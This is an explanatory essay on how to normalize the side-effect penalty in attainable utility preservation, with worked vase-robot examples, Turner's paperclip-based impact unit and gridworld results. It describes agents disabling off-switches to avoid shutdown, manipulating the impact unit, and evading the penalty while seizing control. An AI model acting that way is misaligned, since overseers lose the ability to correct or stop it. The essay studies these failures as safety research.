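# Normalizing the attainable utility penalty: what to divide it by so that λ keeps its meaning

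## Why the raw penalty has no fixed size

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for making a reinforcement learning agent cautious. Such an agent is a program that learns which actions bring it the most reward, a number that its designers attach to progress on a task. The reward usually leaves something out. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase in the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the agent walks through it.

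Under AUP, the agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals. This general penalty replaces an endless list of specific ones, such as penalties for breaking vases or spilling paint. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set out the version that later variants build on in *Conservative Agency*. They argue that goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that can still pursue many arbitrary goals can probably still pursue the one its designers meant but failed to write down.

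The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. The penalty has no natural size, so a value of λ means little by itself. Proposals therefore divide the penalty by another quantity, called the impact unit, but they differ on which quantity to use.

### States, actions and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. One available action is the no-op, written ∅, in which the agent does nothing for one step. Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

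A robot at point A has the task of reaching point B. The direct route takes one step and breaks a vase. A detour through a side square takes two steps and leaves the vase whole. The robot receives a primary reward, the reward for the task itself, of 1 point, once, when it reaches B.

A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point that arrives one step from now is worth 0.9 today, and a point two steps away is worth 0.81. The optimal value of a state, V*(s), is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and acts as well as possible. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* writes it as

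V*(s) = max over policies of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and E stands for the expected value. The action value Q*(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and acts optimally from then on.

At A, the direct route has an action value of 1. The first step of the detour has an action value of 0.9, because the point arrives one step later. The no-op also has a value of 0.9, because the robot can wait one step and then take the direct route. V* at A is therefore 1, and the robot breaks the vase to gain an extra 0.1 points.

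### The raw penalty

AUP computes such values for other goals as well. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never collects and which serve only as gauges. The best discounted reward the agent could expect for one of these goals, if it pursued that goal from now on, is its attainable utility for the goal. The raw penalty for an action adds up how far the action moves all of these gauges, compared with doing nothing:

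penalty(s,a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the optimal action value for the auxiliary reward number i. The bars mean that gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that dodges shutdown raises its attainable utilities relative to being off, and a penalty on losses alone would let that pass.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary rewards. The vase reward gives a point for every step that ends with the vase whole, and the charger reward gives a point for every step that ends with the robot at its charger, which stands at A. If the robot waits, each reward has an attainable value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it takes the direct route, the vase value drops to 0. The charger value drops to 9, because the robot misses one step at the charger before it can return. The raw penalty is 10 + 1 = 11. The first step of the detour leaves the vase value at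 10 and lowers the charger value to 9, for a penalty of 1. The second step adds no penalty, because the charger is one step away from both the side square and B, by the direct route in B's case.

The agent then maximizes the discounted sum of a modified reward:

R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) / unit(s).

With the unit at 1, the direct route scores 1 − 11λ, the detour 0.9 − λ, and standing still 0. For any λ between 0.01 and 0.9, the robot takes the detour, as its designers want. Below 0.01 it takes the direct route and breaks the vase, and above 0.9 it stays at A. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same balance for an agent that has to make an omelette, where the penalty should exceed the small gain from walking through a vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs.

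### The same robot in hundredths of a point

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies the return of every course of action by that number. The best course of action stays the best, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) sets out in general form. A designer who writes "100 hundredths of a point" in place of "1 point" has described the same goal. The raw penalty, however, is a difference between values, and it grows a hundredfold. (Adding a constant to every reward does no harm, because the constant cancels in the difference.)

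The robot, the room and λ = 0.5 stay the same throughout the table, and only the units of the designer's rewards change.

| Primary reward in | Auxiliary rewards in | Direct route | Detour | Standing still | What the robot does | λ that gives the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| points | points | −4.5 | 0.4 | 0 | takes the detour | 0.01 to 0.9 |
| points | hundredths | −549 | −49.1 | 0 | stands still | 0.0001 to 0.009 |
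| hundredths | points | 94.5 | 89.5 | 0 | breaks the vase | 1 to 90 |
| hundredths | hundredths | −450 | 40 | 0 | takes the detour | 0.01 to 0.9 |

The same value of λ produces all three behaviours. Knowing that a designer set λ = 1 wouldn't tell us what the robot does either. It stands still when everything is in points, but the detour and the direct route tie at 89 when only the primary reward is in hundredths.

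Turner and colleagues suggest, loosely, that λ reflects how far the designer suspects the primary reward of being wrong. But a designer can't turn that suspicion into a number without knowing the scale of the rewards. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, count the lack of a principled way to choose λ among the main limitations of the original method. In practice, designers try values until one works. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, includes a simple baseline that subtracts a scaled cost from the reward. Training with scales of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 gave widely different trade-offs between reward and cost, and finding a good scale by trial and error took a lot of time and resources.

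### Where the arbitrary size comes from

The auxiliary rewards are the most obvious reason the raw penalty has no fixed size. The designer picks them and the agent never receives them, so their scale affects only the penalty. The raw penalty is also a sum over these rewards, so thirty goals of similar size give a penalty about six times as large as five. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by averaging over the goals, which is one case of the "weighting or normalizing factor" in their general formula for such penalties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also averages, and it restricts every auxiliary utility to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the penalty in that range too. This caps the penalty but doesn't fix its size, since a goal whose utility never exceeds 0.01 also satisfies the bound. If the goals are drawn at random, the designer still has to choose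 the distribution of reward functions they come from. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats the penalty for random goals as a sampled estimate of an average over that distribution.

The penalty is subtracted from the primary reward, which has its own scale. Multiplying the primary reward by 100 makes every penalty a hundred times weaker relative to it, and Turner and colleagues prove that λ must rise by the same factor to restore the old behaviour. Dividing the penalty by something built only from auxiliary values does not remove this dependence. The size of the primary reward also determines how much damage a good enough outcome can justify. For this reason, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which proposed the general form "goal minus weighted impact" before AUP existed, called for a goal with an upper bound. With an unbounded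 goal, a large enough gain would outweigh any amount of impact, whatever the weight.

The discount factor also affects the penalty's size, though less visibly. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), a sum that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses to normalize discounted reward. A value can therefore reach 1/(1−γ) times the largest one-step reward, which is 10 times for γ = 0.9 and 100 times for γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and a default γ of 0.996, so each value could reach 250. The raw penalty for a single action could in principle reach 7,500, while the primary reward for finishing the task was 1.

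Changing γ, unlike changing from points to hundredths, scales some penalties more than others. If the designer raises the robot's γ from 0.9 to 0.99, the penalty for the lost vase grows from 10 to 100, because the loss is permanent and the robot now gives the future more weight. The penalty for one missed step at the charger stays at 1. With λ = 0.005, the robot breaks the vase at the lower γ and spares it at the higher one. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, multiplies all returns by 1−γ to keep them within the range of the rewards. This would hold the vase penalty at 1 for every γ, but the charger penalty would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01 when γ rises. No single factor keeps the penalties for both permanent and temporary effects the same when γ changes.

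Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action can fall on either side of this divide, depending on what it is compared with. An agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it remains on. The penalty for disabling the switch is 1 if the comparison is with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it, but 1/(1−γ), or 250 at their default setting, if the comparison is with the shutdown itself.

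### What an impact unit should do

Dividing the penalty by a well-chosen unit could remove much of this arbitrariness. The unit has to meet five requirements, which follow from the robot's problems and from the unit's use as a denominator.

- It should cancel arbitrary scales. When the designer rewrites the auxiliary rewards in hundredths, the penalty grows a hundredfold, and the unit should grow a hundredfold with it. Ideally λ would also keep its meaning when the primary reward changes scale.

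- The unit has to stay above zero, and some way above it. If it fell from 1 to 0.001, the detour's harmless penalty of 1 would become 1,000 and the robot would freeze. A negative unit would turn the penalty into a bonus for causing damage. Turner and colleagues accordingly require a positive divisor in every state.

- A λ that works in one environment should work in the next, because the reason for testing an agent in a safe place is to learn how to set it in a dangerous one. Ordinary statistical scaling may not be enough for this. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, divided the costs in each of five simulated environments by their standard deviation there. They then looked for the largest λ up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the return it earned with λ at zero. The answer was 1 in a small grid world, 10 in two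 of the other environments and 30 in the remaining two. Their λ makes costly actions less probable and does not subtract anything from a reward, so the figures do not transfer to AUP, but the thirtyfold spread is a warning. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) points to a likely reason in a related family of methods: the long-run cost of an action depends on the dynamics of the environment as well as on the size of the individual costs.

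- The penalty should remain sensible as the agent's abilities change. Suppose the robot learns to glue a vase together in one step. Breaking the vase then costs the vase goal 1 point and no longer 10, and the lower penalty is right, because the damage has become reversible. Suppose instead that it finds a faster way to earn the charger reward, and that the unit triples as a result. The charge for a vase that it still cannot mend falls to a third, although the loss is as large as before.

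- The agent should not be able to move the unit to its own advantage. Most candidate units depend on the current state, and the agent's actions change the state. A robot that could cheaply double its unit would halve the price of everything it did afterwards. This is hard to square with a unit that follows the agent's abilities, since becoming more able is one of the things an agent can do on purpose.

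## Dividing by the cost of a small reference action

When Alex Turner, lead author on *Conservative Agency*, first proposed AUP in 2018, he scaled the penalty by that of a small reference action. He thought designers had almost no chance of working out a sensible scale themselves, so he had the agent compute one. The designers build a device that, on command, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The agent estimates the raw penalty for giving that command. Turner calls this estimate the ImpactUnit, and the agent divides every other penalty by it.

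### From goals to paperclips

The 2018 version defines goals a little differently from the later one. A goal is a utility function u, which gives a stretch of the agent's history (its actions and observations) a score between 0 and 1. The attainable utility Q_u is the best score the agent could expect over the next m steps, without discounting. After a shutdown every score is 0. The raw penalty for an action a is

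Penalty(a) = Σ_u 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |E[Q_u(inaction)] − E[Q_u(action)]|.

The sum runs over all computable utility functions, and ℓ(u) is the length of the program that computes u, so simpler goals get more weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so the penalty also stays between 0 and 1. A real designer would have to pick a few goals, and Turner averages over three or four in his worked examples.

"Inaction" and "action" stand for two imagined futures. In both, the agent follows its plan up to the step in question. It then skips the action in one future and takes it in the other, and does nothing for the rest of the plan. Turner compares the two futures immediately after the action to get an immediate penalty, and at the end of the plan to get a long-term one. The agent's penalty is the larger of the two, because some effects, such as a temporary self-improvement, fade before the plan ends. The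 smaller penalty could still include impact that the larger one misses. Halving N, the budget in the next formula, accounts for this because twice the larger of two numbers is at least their sum.

The agent then scores a plan by

u′(plan) = u(plan) − Σ_k Penalty(a_k) / (N × ImpactUnit),

where u is now the agent's primary utility, a_k are the actions in the plan and N is a positive whole number, the impact budget. In the notation of the general AUP objective, the unit is the ImpactUnit and λ is 1/N.

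This score covers only future actions, so an unlucky agent could repeat a failing action forever. Suppose pressing a button incurs a scaled penalty of 0.1 and is expected to bring 0.5 utility. If the press brings nothing, the next one scores the same as the first, and the agent presses again. Turner therefore also subtracts all past penalties from any plan that involves further action. A plan to do nothing from now on is exempt, so stopping never incurs a penalty. After five failed presses, the past penalties total 0.5, and a sixth press would bring the total to 0.6, more than the 0.5 utility it is expected to bring. The total resets to zero at the end of each epoch, a period that Turner wants to be much longer than any plan, for example 100 years.

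### How N becomes a hard limit

Because the primary utility lies between 0 and 1, N sets a hard limit on impact as well as a trade-off. The agent never chooses an action whose scaled penalty, Penalty(a) / (N × ImpactUnit), is greater than 1, however useful the action is. A plan that begins with such an action has a utility of at most 1, and past and later penalties can only lower its score further, so its total is below 0. Doing nothing scores higher because it incurs no penalty and has a utility of at least 0.

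The same reasoning applies to the running total. If the combined impact of past actions and the next one exceeds N paperclips' worth, the plan scores below 0 and the agent stops. Turner can therefore tell the designers, before they switch the agent on, that it will have at most N paperclips' worth of impact per epoch. This limit applies to impact as the agent estimates it, so an agent with a bad model of the world could still have a larger impact. The limit also depends on the range of the primary utility, and would be 100N paperclips if the utility ran from 0 to 100.

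The robot with the vase shows what the limit does and doesn't exclude. Suppose the paperclip device draws a little power from the robot's charger, which lowers the charger goal by 0.1 and leaves the vase goal alone. The ImpactUnit is then 0.1. The detour, with its raw penalty of 1, costs 10 paperclips, and the direct route through the vase costs 110. (The robot's penalties use discounted values and can exceed 1, but the division works in the same way.)

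| N | Standing still | Detour: 0.9 − 10/N | Direct route: 1 − 110/N | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | stands still |
| 100 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | takes the detour |
| 500 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 | takes the detour |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.895 | 0.945 | breaks the vase |

The hard limit rules out the direct route only when N is below 110. Between 110 and 1,000, the limit allows the robot to break the vase, but the robot avoids it because the extra 0.1 points don't outweigh another 100 paperclips' worth of penalty. Above 1,000 they do, so the robot breaks the vase.

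If the designer rewrites both auxiliary rewards in hundredths of a point, the direct route's raw penalty becomes 1,100 and the unit, the raw penalty for making one paperclip, becomes 10. The direct route's penalty is therefore still 110 units. Dividing by the unit cancels the change of scale, which the raw penalty alone did not, but only when all the auxiliary rewards are rescaled together. If the designer rescales only the vase reward, the unit stays at 0.1, because making a paperclip doesn't affect the vase, and the direct route's penalty rises to 10,010 units.

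Turner also expected the unit to adjust automatically to how far ahead the agent looks, because a longer horizon should change the paperclip's penalty along with every other penalty. The robot is a counterexample, because a higher γ raises the penalty for the lost vase but not for a brief dip at the charger. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the direct route's penalty rises from 110 paperclips to 1,010, while the detour's stays at 10.

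Turner illustrates the limit with an off-switch. An agent has three goals, one for being in each of three squares, and it thinks a person is 95% likely to switch it off. Disabling the switch would let it score 1 on all three goals in the cases where it would otherwise have scored 0, so the raw penalty is 0.95. With N = 1 and an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which rules out the action. A lower chance of shutdown, p, doesn't make the action worthwhile, because the scaled penalty is 2p and disabling the switch can add at most p to the agent's utility. At N = 3, however, the scaled penalty falls to about 0.67p, so disabling the switch can be worthwhile.

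### Keeping the unit small

Measuring the budget in paperclips gives the agent a reason to raise the penalty for making one. If the robot could rewire the device to raise that penalty from 0.1 to 2, the direct route would have the same penalty as 5.5 paperclips, and at N = 100 the robot would break the vase. Turner effectively bans any action that the agent expects to raise the unit by adding a scaled penalty of 1.01 to it, since the agent never takes an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1.

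The device's penalty might also be high by accident, for example because it has jammed or uses up wire that other goals depend on. Turner suggests measuring about 50 similar small actions and taking the smallest nonzero penalty. One device without such a problem is enough to keep the unit small. The unit can be smaller than the impact of one paperclip, but not larger.

He would go further and keep the smallest non-zero value that the agent has ever computed. An agent that had burned through almost all its resources would find even a paperclip costly, and a freshly measured unit would loosen the budget just when there was least left to protect. An old minimum prevents that. Turner's stated reason is somewhat different: he wanted the unit to stay in step with current circumstances even if the agent came to hold strange beliefs about its own shutdown. But a minimum follows circumstances in one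 direction only. If c_t is the cost measured at step t, the unit is

unit_t = min(unit_(t−1), c_t),

which can never be larger than unit_(t−1).

A single serious underestimate therefore makes the unit too small permanently. Suppose the robot's model once estimates the cost of a paperclip at 0.001. The next estimate is back at 0.1, but the unit stays at 0.001. The detour now costs 1,000 paperclips, and at N = 100 it scores −9.1. The robot stands still from then on, unless the designer raises N above 1,111. Such errors become likely over a long run. If the model makes 50 estimates per step, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a serious underestimate, the chance of at least one in 20,000 steps is about 63%.

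The running minimum also weakens one of Turner's theorems. He proved that the agent's valuation of a plan stays the same while it carries the plan out, provided the unit is constant. He argued informally that this also holds for a unit the agent keeps recalculating, because an agent never expects its own estimates to drift in a particular direction. But it can expect their minimum to fall. If the unit is 0.1 and the next estimate is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.12, the expected estimate is 0.1, but the expected minimum is 0.09. An agent that foresees this has a reason to use its budget early, before a smaller unit makes the penalties larger.

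An ordinary action receives the larger of its immediate and long-term penalties, but Turner computes the ImpactUnit from the immediate penalty alone. Nearly every action slightly changes the chance that people will shut the agent down, and shutdown sets all attainable utilities to 0. Suppose an agent's attainable utilities average 0.5 and making a paperclip has an immediate penalty of 0.0002. If making the paperclip also shifts the chance of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point, the long-term penalty is about 0.0005. Including it would make the unit two and a half times as large, even though the paperclip would take the same wire and energy to make. Turner acknowledged that leaving it out makes the unit short-sighted, so the unit may scale actions with delayed effects badly.

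Dividing by a unit of zero is undefined, so that case needs its own rule. If either the immediate or the long-term penalty for the paperclip is zero at the current step, every action except the no-op receives a scaled penalty of 1.01. The agent then does nothing and ideally signals that it has entered this state, so that its operators can take it offline.

This rule stops an agent that could otherwise do lasting damage at no extra penalty. If an agent is certain it will be off by the end of the epoch whatever it does, it expects every attainable utility to be 0 at that point, so all its long-term penalties are 0. The long-term penalty for the paperclip is therefore 0 too, which triggers the stop. The rule also stops an imaginary agent with perfect control over every particle in the universe, because such an agent could reverse anything and would incur no penalty for a paperclip. Turner called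 that result trivial.

### Splitting a plan into smaller steps

An agent with a limit on its total penalty might try to split a large action into smaller ones, each with a negligible penalty. Turner showed that this never reduces the total. Suppose a robot plans to open a door, cross the room and sit down. For one auxiliary goal, the attainable utility at the end of the plan is 0.80 if the robot does nothing, 0.70 if it only opens the door, 0.75 if it also crosses the room and 0.72 if it completes the plan. The penalty for the plan is |0.72 − 0.80| = 0.08 as a single action and 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.18 as three actions.

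The general rule is the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the straight line:

|x_n − x_0| ≤ |x_1 − x_0| + |x_2 − x_1| + … + |x_n − x_(n−1)|.

Here x_k is the attainable utility if the agent carries out the first k steps and then waits. The inequality holds for every goal, so it also holds for the weighted sum over goals. The command to the paperclip device is still a single action, so the unit doesn't change, and the penalty measured in paperclips can only stay the same or rise. The argument requires all the values to refer to the same moment, the end of the plan. It covers the long-term penalty but doesn't carry over directly to the immediate one, which the agent measures at a different time for each step.

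For the same reason, the agent gets no credit for undoing what it has done. A robot that breaks a vase and then mends it is penalized for both changes, because the penalties are absolute values and can't cancel each other.

The drawback is that the total penalty for a plan depends on the designer's choice of time step. A controller that acts a hundred times a second may be penalized far more for crossing a room than one that acts once a second, if each small correction raises some attainable utility and the next lowers it again. Several readers thought the penalty should not depend on this choice, and Turner agreed that this made intuitive sense. Penalizing only the difference made by the whole plan would reduce the dependence, but the agent would then value the same plan differently after starting it. Turner later reported that he had tentatively found a form of the long-term penalty that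 settles on one value however finely the designer divides the actions.

### A solar system's worth of computing power

Turner claimed that the penalties should stay roughly the same even if the agent gained a solar system's worth of matter, all converted into computing hardware, because the agent keeps recalculating the ImpactUnit. The agent might make several times as many paperclips, but only by finding more efficient ways to use the same impact budget.

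In one sense this is true by definition, since the budget is N units whatever the agent can do. The claim is informative only if N units still allow about the same actions. An action's normalized penalty is its raw penalty divided by the paperclip's. Suppose the new hardware multiplies the paperclip's raw penalty by α and another action's by β. That action's normalized penalty changes by a factor of β/α, so the claim requires α and β to be about equal for every action that matters.

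That is plausible for actions that use a little of the same resource. Suppose moving a crate takes as much energy as making five paperclips. If each unit of energy becomes a hundred times less important, both penalties shrink a hundredfold, and moving the crate is still penalized as much as making five paperclips. Turner had such cases in mind when he wrote that he expected the unit to vary with the impacts it scales.

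But energy is only part of what an action can cost. Suppose better hardware lets the vase robot make up for the device's power draw ten times as well, so that a paperclip costs 0.01. The detour still keeps the robot from its charger for one step, which still costs 1. The detour therefore costs as much as 100 paperclips instead of 10. At N = 100, the detour's score falls from 0.8 to −0.1, so the more capable robot stands still.

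Turner's safeguard, which uses the smallest unit ever computed, causes a different failure. Suppose the hardware lets the agent achieve ten times as much for every goal, so that all raw penalties grow tenfold. A freshly measured unit would also grow tenfold, leaving the scaled penalties unchanged, but the running minimum stays the same. The detour's penalty is therefore 100 paperclip units again, and the robot again stands still. With the running minimum in place, the claim can hold only when the paperclip's raw penalty falls or stays the same.

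Both failures make the agent too cautious, which is safer than making it too reckless. But the penalty can also become too small when the agent is very capable. An agent that could rebuild a demolished house in a second would lose almost nothing by demolishing it, so the penalty would be close to zero even if the demolition harmed the family living there. Turner uses the agent's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability, and the gap between the two widens as the agent becomes more capable. His experiments don't settle how serious this problem is, since he ran them in seven small grid worlds where the agent's abilities stay fixed.

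### Objections to the paperclip

The most discussed worry was that making a paperclip might have an unusually small penalty. People built the device, understand it and expect the agent to use it. One critic pointed out that almost anything else the agent does could make them slightly more likely to switch it off. The long-term penalty for ordinary actions includes that shift, but the unit includes only the paperclip's immediate penalty. For the agent whose attainable utilities average 0.5, an action that raises the chance of shutdown by two percentage points has a raw penalty of about 0.01. At 0.0002 per paperclip, that equals 50 paperclips, which is the agent's whole budget when N = 50.

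Turner granted that this might happen and said he went back and forth on whether it was a flaw. He reasoned that the more people approve of an action, the less it should change the chance of shutdown, so the extra penalty would fall mainly on things they dislike. He thought this gave the agent a modest awareness of human values without anyone having to program it in. The critic replied that this effect depends heavily on the environment, and that an impact measure that relies on people's approval lacks the independence from their values that Turner had wanted. I find the critic more persuasive because the penalty counts shifts in both directions, so an action that made people less likely to switch the agent off would be penalized just as much.

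A simpler objection to the ban on raising the unit is that almost any action slightly changes the penalty for making a paperclip, and without further information, about half of actions should raise it. The ban would then remove about half of the agent's actions, which could cripple an agent that has only a few small ones. Turner called this a great point. Tolerating very small increases would help, but the designer would have to decide how small. The running minimum also makes the ban largely unnecessary, because an agent can't raise a minimum. By raising the penalty for making a paperclip, it could only keep the minimum from falling further.

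The same critic had a broader objection underlying both of these. A scaled penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all the requirements that Turner had published for an impact measure, because he had not required that the agent be able to do anything. Turner answered that he had concentrated on ruling out bad behaviour and expected loosening the penalty to be the easy part. The critic suspected that all the difficulty might lie in loosening it. The safeguards on the unit partly support this suspicion, since each either lowers the unit or forbids something.

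The unit can also be too large for a reason that taking the smallest of 50 penalties doesn't fix. The set of all computable utility functions includes some that penalize every action other than the no-op, which adds a fixed amount to the penalty for each action, including the paperclip. Turner expected the division to smooth this out, and it does keep the added amount below one unit. But it also brings the other scaled penalties closer together. If the added amount is 0.5, the penalty is 0.6 for the robot's paperclip, 1.5 for the detour and 11.5 for the direct route. Dividing by the paperclip's penalty then gives 2.5 for the detour and about 19 for the direct route, instead of 10 and 110. The robot starts breaking the vase once N exceeds about 167, instead of 1,000.

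Another critic objected to the penalty itself, and the debate returned to the choice of unit. Suppose an agent could seize control in 100 steps and would do so first whatever its goal. Each step towards control would normally bring every goal one step closer and so incur a penalty. The agent therefore builds a gadget that delays it by one step unless it idles at some point along the way. Acting now and idling now then leave every goal equally far off, so the immediate penalty for each step is close to zero. Changing the unit doesn't help, because zero divided by any unit is still zero.

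Turner replied that the long-term penalty would still apply to the plan, and that building the gadget would also incur a large penalty, since it sets every goal back by a step. He also proposed a separate filter against actions that don't advance the agent's own goal. The critic answered that the filter would block useful work as well, and that useful work also sets other goals back. In a grid world, for example, almost every move takes the agent closer to some goals and further from others. In Turner's view, the unit determines which penalties are normal. In a grid world, a move is itself the reference action, so its penalty is about one unit. Where the unit is the penalty for making one paperclip, delaying every goal incurs a penalty of many units. The critic wasn't convinced, because a factory robot that moves its arm by a centimetre may delay other goals just as much as one that works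 on the gadget.

In the vase robot example, the choice of reference action changes what the robot does. If the reference action is one step away from the charger, the unit is 1, so the detour has a penalty of 1 unit and the direct route 11. At N = 150, the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase, because that route scores 0.927 and the detour 0.893. If the reference action is instead the paperclip, with the same N, the robot takes the detour, which scores 0.83 against 0.27 for the direct route. We therefore learn little from a reported budget of 150 unless we also know the reference action.

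## Dividing by the total attainable auxiliary reward

The 2019 version of AUP can do without a paperclip device. Turner and colleagues still let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action. In their own experiments, though, they divided by the total that the agent could attain for its auxiliary goals if it waited for one step:

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s,∅).

Dividing by the total attainable auxiliary reward takes almost no extra computation, because the agent already needs every Qᵢ(s,∅) to compute the raw penalty. The auxiliary rewards must be positive so that the total stays above zero.

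If the robot waits at point A, the vase goal and the charger goal each have a value of 10, so SCALE is 20. Dividing by SCALE reduces the direct route's penalty from 11 to 0.55, and the detour's scaled penalty is 0.05. The direct route therefore scores 1 − 0.55λ and the detour 0.9 − 0.05λ. The robot takes the detour for any λ between 0.2 and 18.

A higher discount factor no longer inflates the penalty for permanent damage. When γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the raw penalty for the lost vase grows from 10 to 100, but SCALE grows from 20 to 200, so the scaled penalty stays at 0.5. The scaled penalty for the brief absence from the charger, however, falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

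### Losses have a ceiling and gains do not

If an action only lowers attainable utilities, its scaled penalty is the share of the total that the action removes. That share can't exceed 1, because positive rewards can't produce a negative value. In the notation of the 2018 proposal, where λ is 1/N, a budget of N = 1 would cover the loss of everything the agent could attain.

Gains have no such ceiling, and the divisor makes the penalty for some of them surprisingly large. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan gave Turner the example of an agent that opens a door on its way out of a house. Unless the agent closes the door, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Closing the door raises the vase goal's value compared with doing nothing, so AUP penalizes it. Turner agreed that comparing each action with waiting doesn't distinguish the wind from a person's response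 to what the agent has done.

Dividing by SCALE makes this case worse. Suppose the vase robot has opened such a door. If it waits, the vase breaks, so the vase goal contributes 0 to SCALE and the charger goal contributes 10. Closing the door restores 10 points of vase value, so the scaled penalty is 10/10 = 1. Breaking a vase that was in no danger has a scaled penalty of 10/20 = 0.5. The raw penalty is 10 in both cases, but after scaling, the penalty for saving the vase is twice the penalty for breaking it.

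### Five small levels

Turner and colleagues tested this version in five gridworlds, small grids of squares in which the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing.

- In Options, a crate stands in the agent's way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route.
- In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them.
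- In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. It can't reach the goal without doing so, and the designers want it to accept the shutdown.
- In Offset, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its destruction. The agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase, and it should not put the vase back on the belt afterwards.
- In Interference, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should reach its goal without stopping the pallet.

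The primary reward was 1 for completing the task. A separate performance score, which the agent never saw, subtracted 2 for the side effect, so an agent that finished the task and caused the damage scored −1. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew the 30 auxiliary rewards at random, state by state. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. The agent learned by Q-learning, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of each action using the reward received and the estimate for the next state. It acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then spent another 2,000 mostly taking the action that looked best under the penalized reward, with some random exploration. The learning curves average 50 trials.

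This "model-free" agent compared acting once with waiting once. A planning agent used the auxiliary values the model-free agent had learned and a perfect model of the level. It compared acting and then waiting with waiting throughout, up to the ninth step, so the penalty could include delayed effects. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

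| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model-free AUP | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Penalizes only decreases | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

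The scaled penalty gave the model-free agent in Correction little reason to leave the off-switch alone. In the earlier off-switch example, disabling the switch has a raw penalty of 1 compared with waiting one step, and the value of waiting is 249. The scaled penalty is therefore 1/249, or about 0.004, and at λ = 0.67 the agent gives up less than 0.003 points to avoid shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's doctoral thesis, reports that this agent left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1.

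The comparison also included relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' side-effect penalty. It measures the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each state, compared with a baseline. Turner and colleagues reproduced it with one auxiliary reward per state and clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1, so that states more steps away count for less. They used λ = 0.2 to match the earlier results.

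Relative reachability failed Correction because it penalizes only decreases in values, and avoiding shutdown doesn't lower any. It also failed Offset because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. The agent therefore kept incurring penalties for the intact vase until it put the vase back.

These failures can't show how much the divisor helped, because none of the variants in the table removes SCALE or replaces it with another unit. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to its baseline and to penalizing changes in both directions, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five levels with the same two choices. Krakovna and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Both relative reachability and attainable utility did well in their three main test environments when the agent compared each action with doing nothing at that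 step.

### What the sweep over λ found

Better evidence comes from trials in which Turner and colleagues varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary rewards for the model-free agent. In Options, small λ led to side effects as the scaled penalty shrank. Above λ = 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal, even though the levels differed and the auxiliary rewards were random.

A rough calculation shows why a weight below 1 can still protect the crate. Suppose the agent can reach 40 states, and pushing the crate into the corner cuts off half of them. Each auxiliary goal depends mainly on the best state within reach. The highest of 40 random rewards between 0 and 1 averages about 0.976, and the highest of 20 about 0.952, so the scaled penalty is only about 0.024. But with γ = 0.996, two extra steps reduce the value of the goal by only 0.8%. If reaching the goal pays 1 − λ, the longer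 route is better when

0.024λ > 0.008(1 − λ),

which holds for λ above about 0.25. (This leaves out the penalties for ordinary moves.) At λ = 0.67, the penalty for the crate is about six times the cost of the delay.

As few as five auxiliary rewards were enough, which is surprising because if most goals were unrelated, the agent would need a huge random sample to include one that discouraged the side effect. Turner's informal explanation on AXRP was that some changes affect nearly all goals. For example, an agent that dies can't pursue any of them, while becoming faster helps it pursue most of them. He said he had no formal explanation when he wrote the paper.

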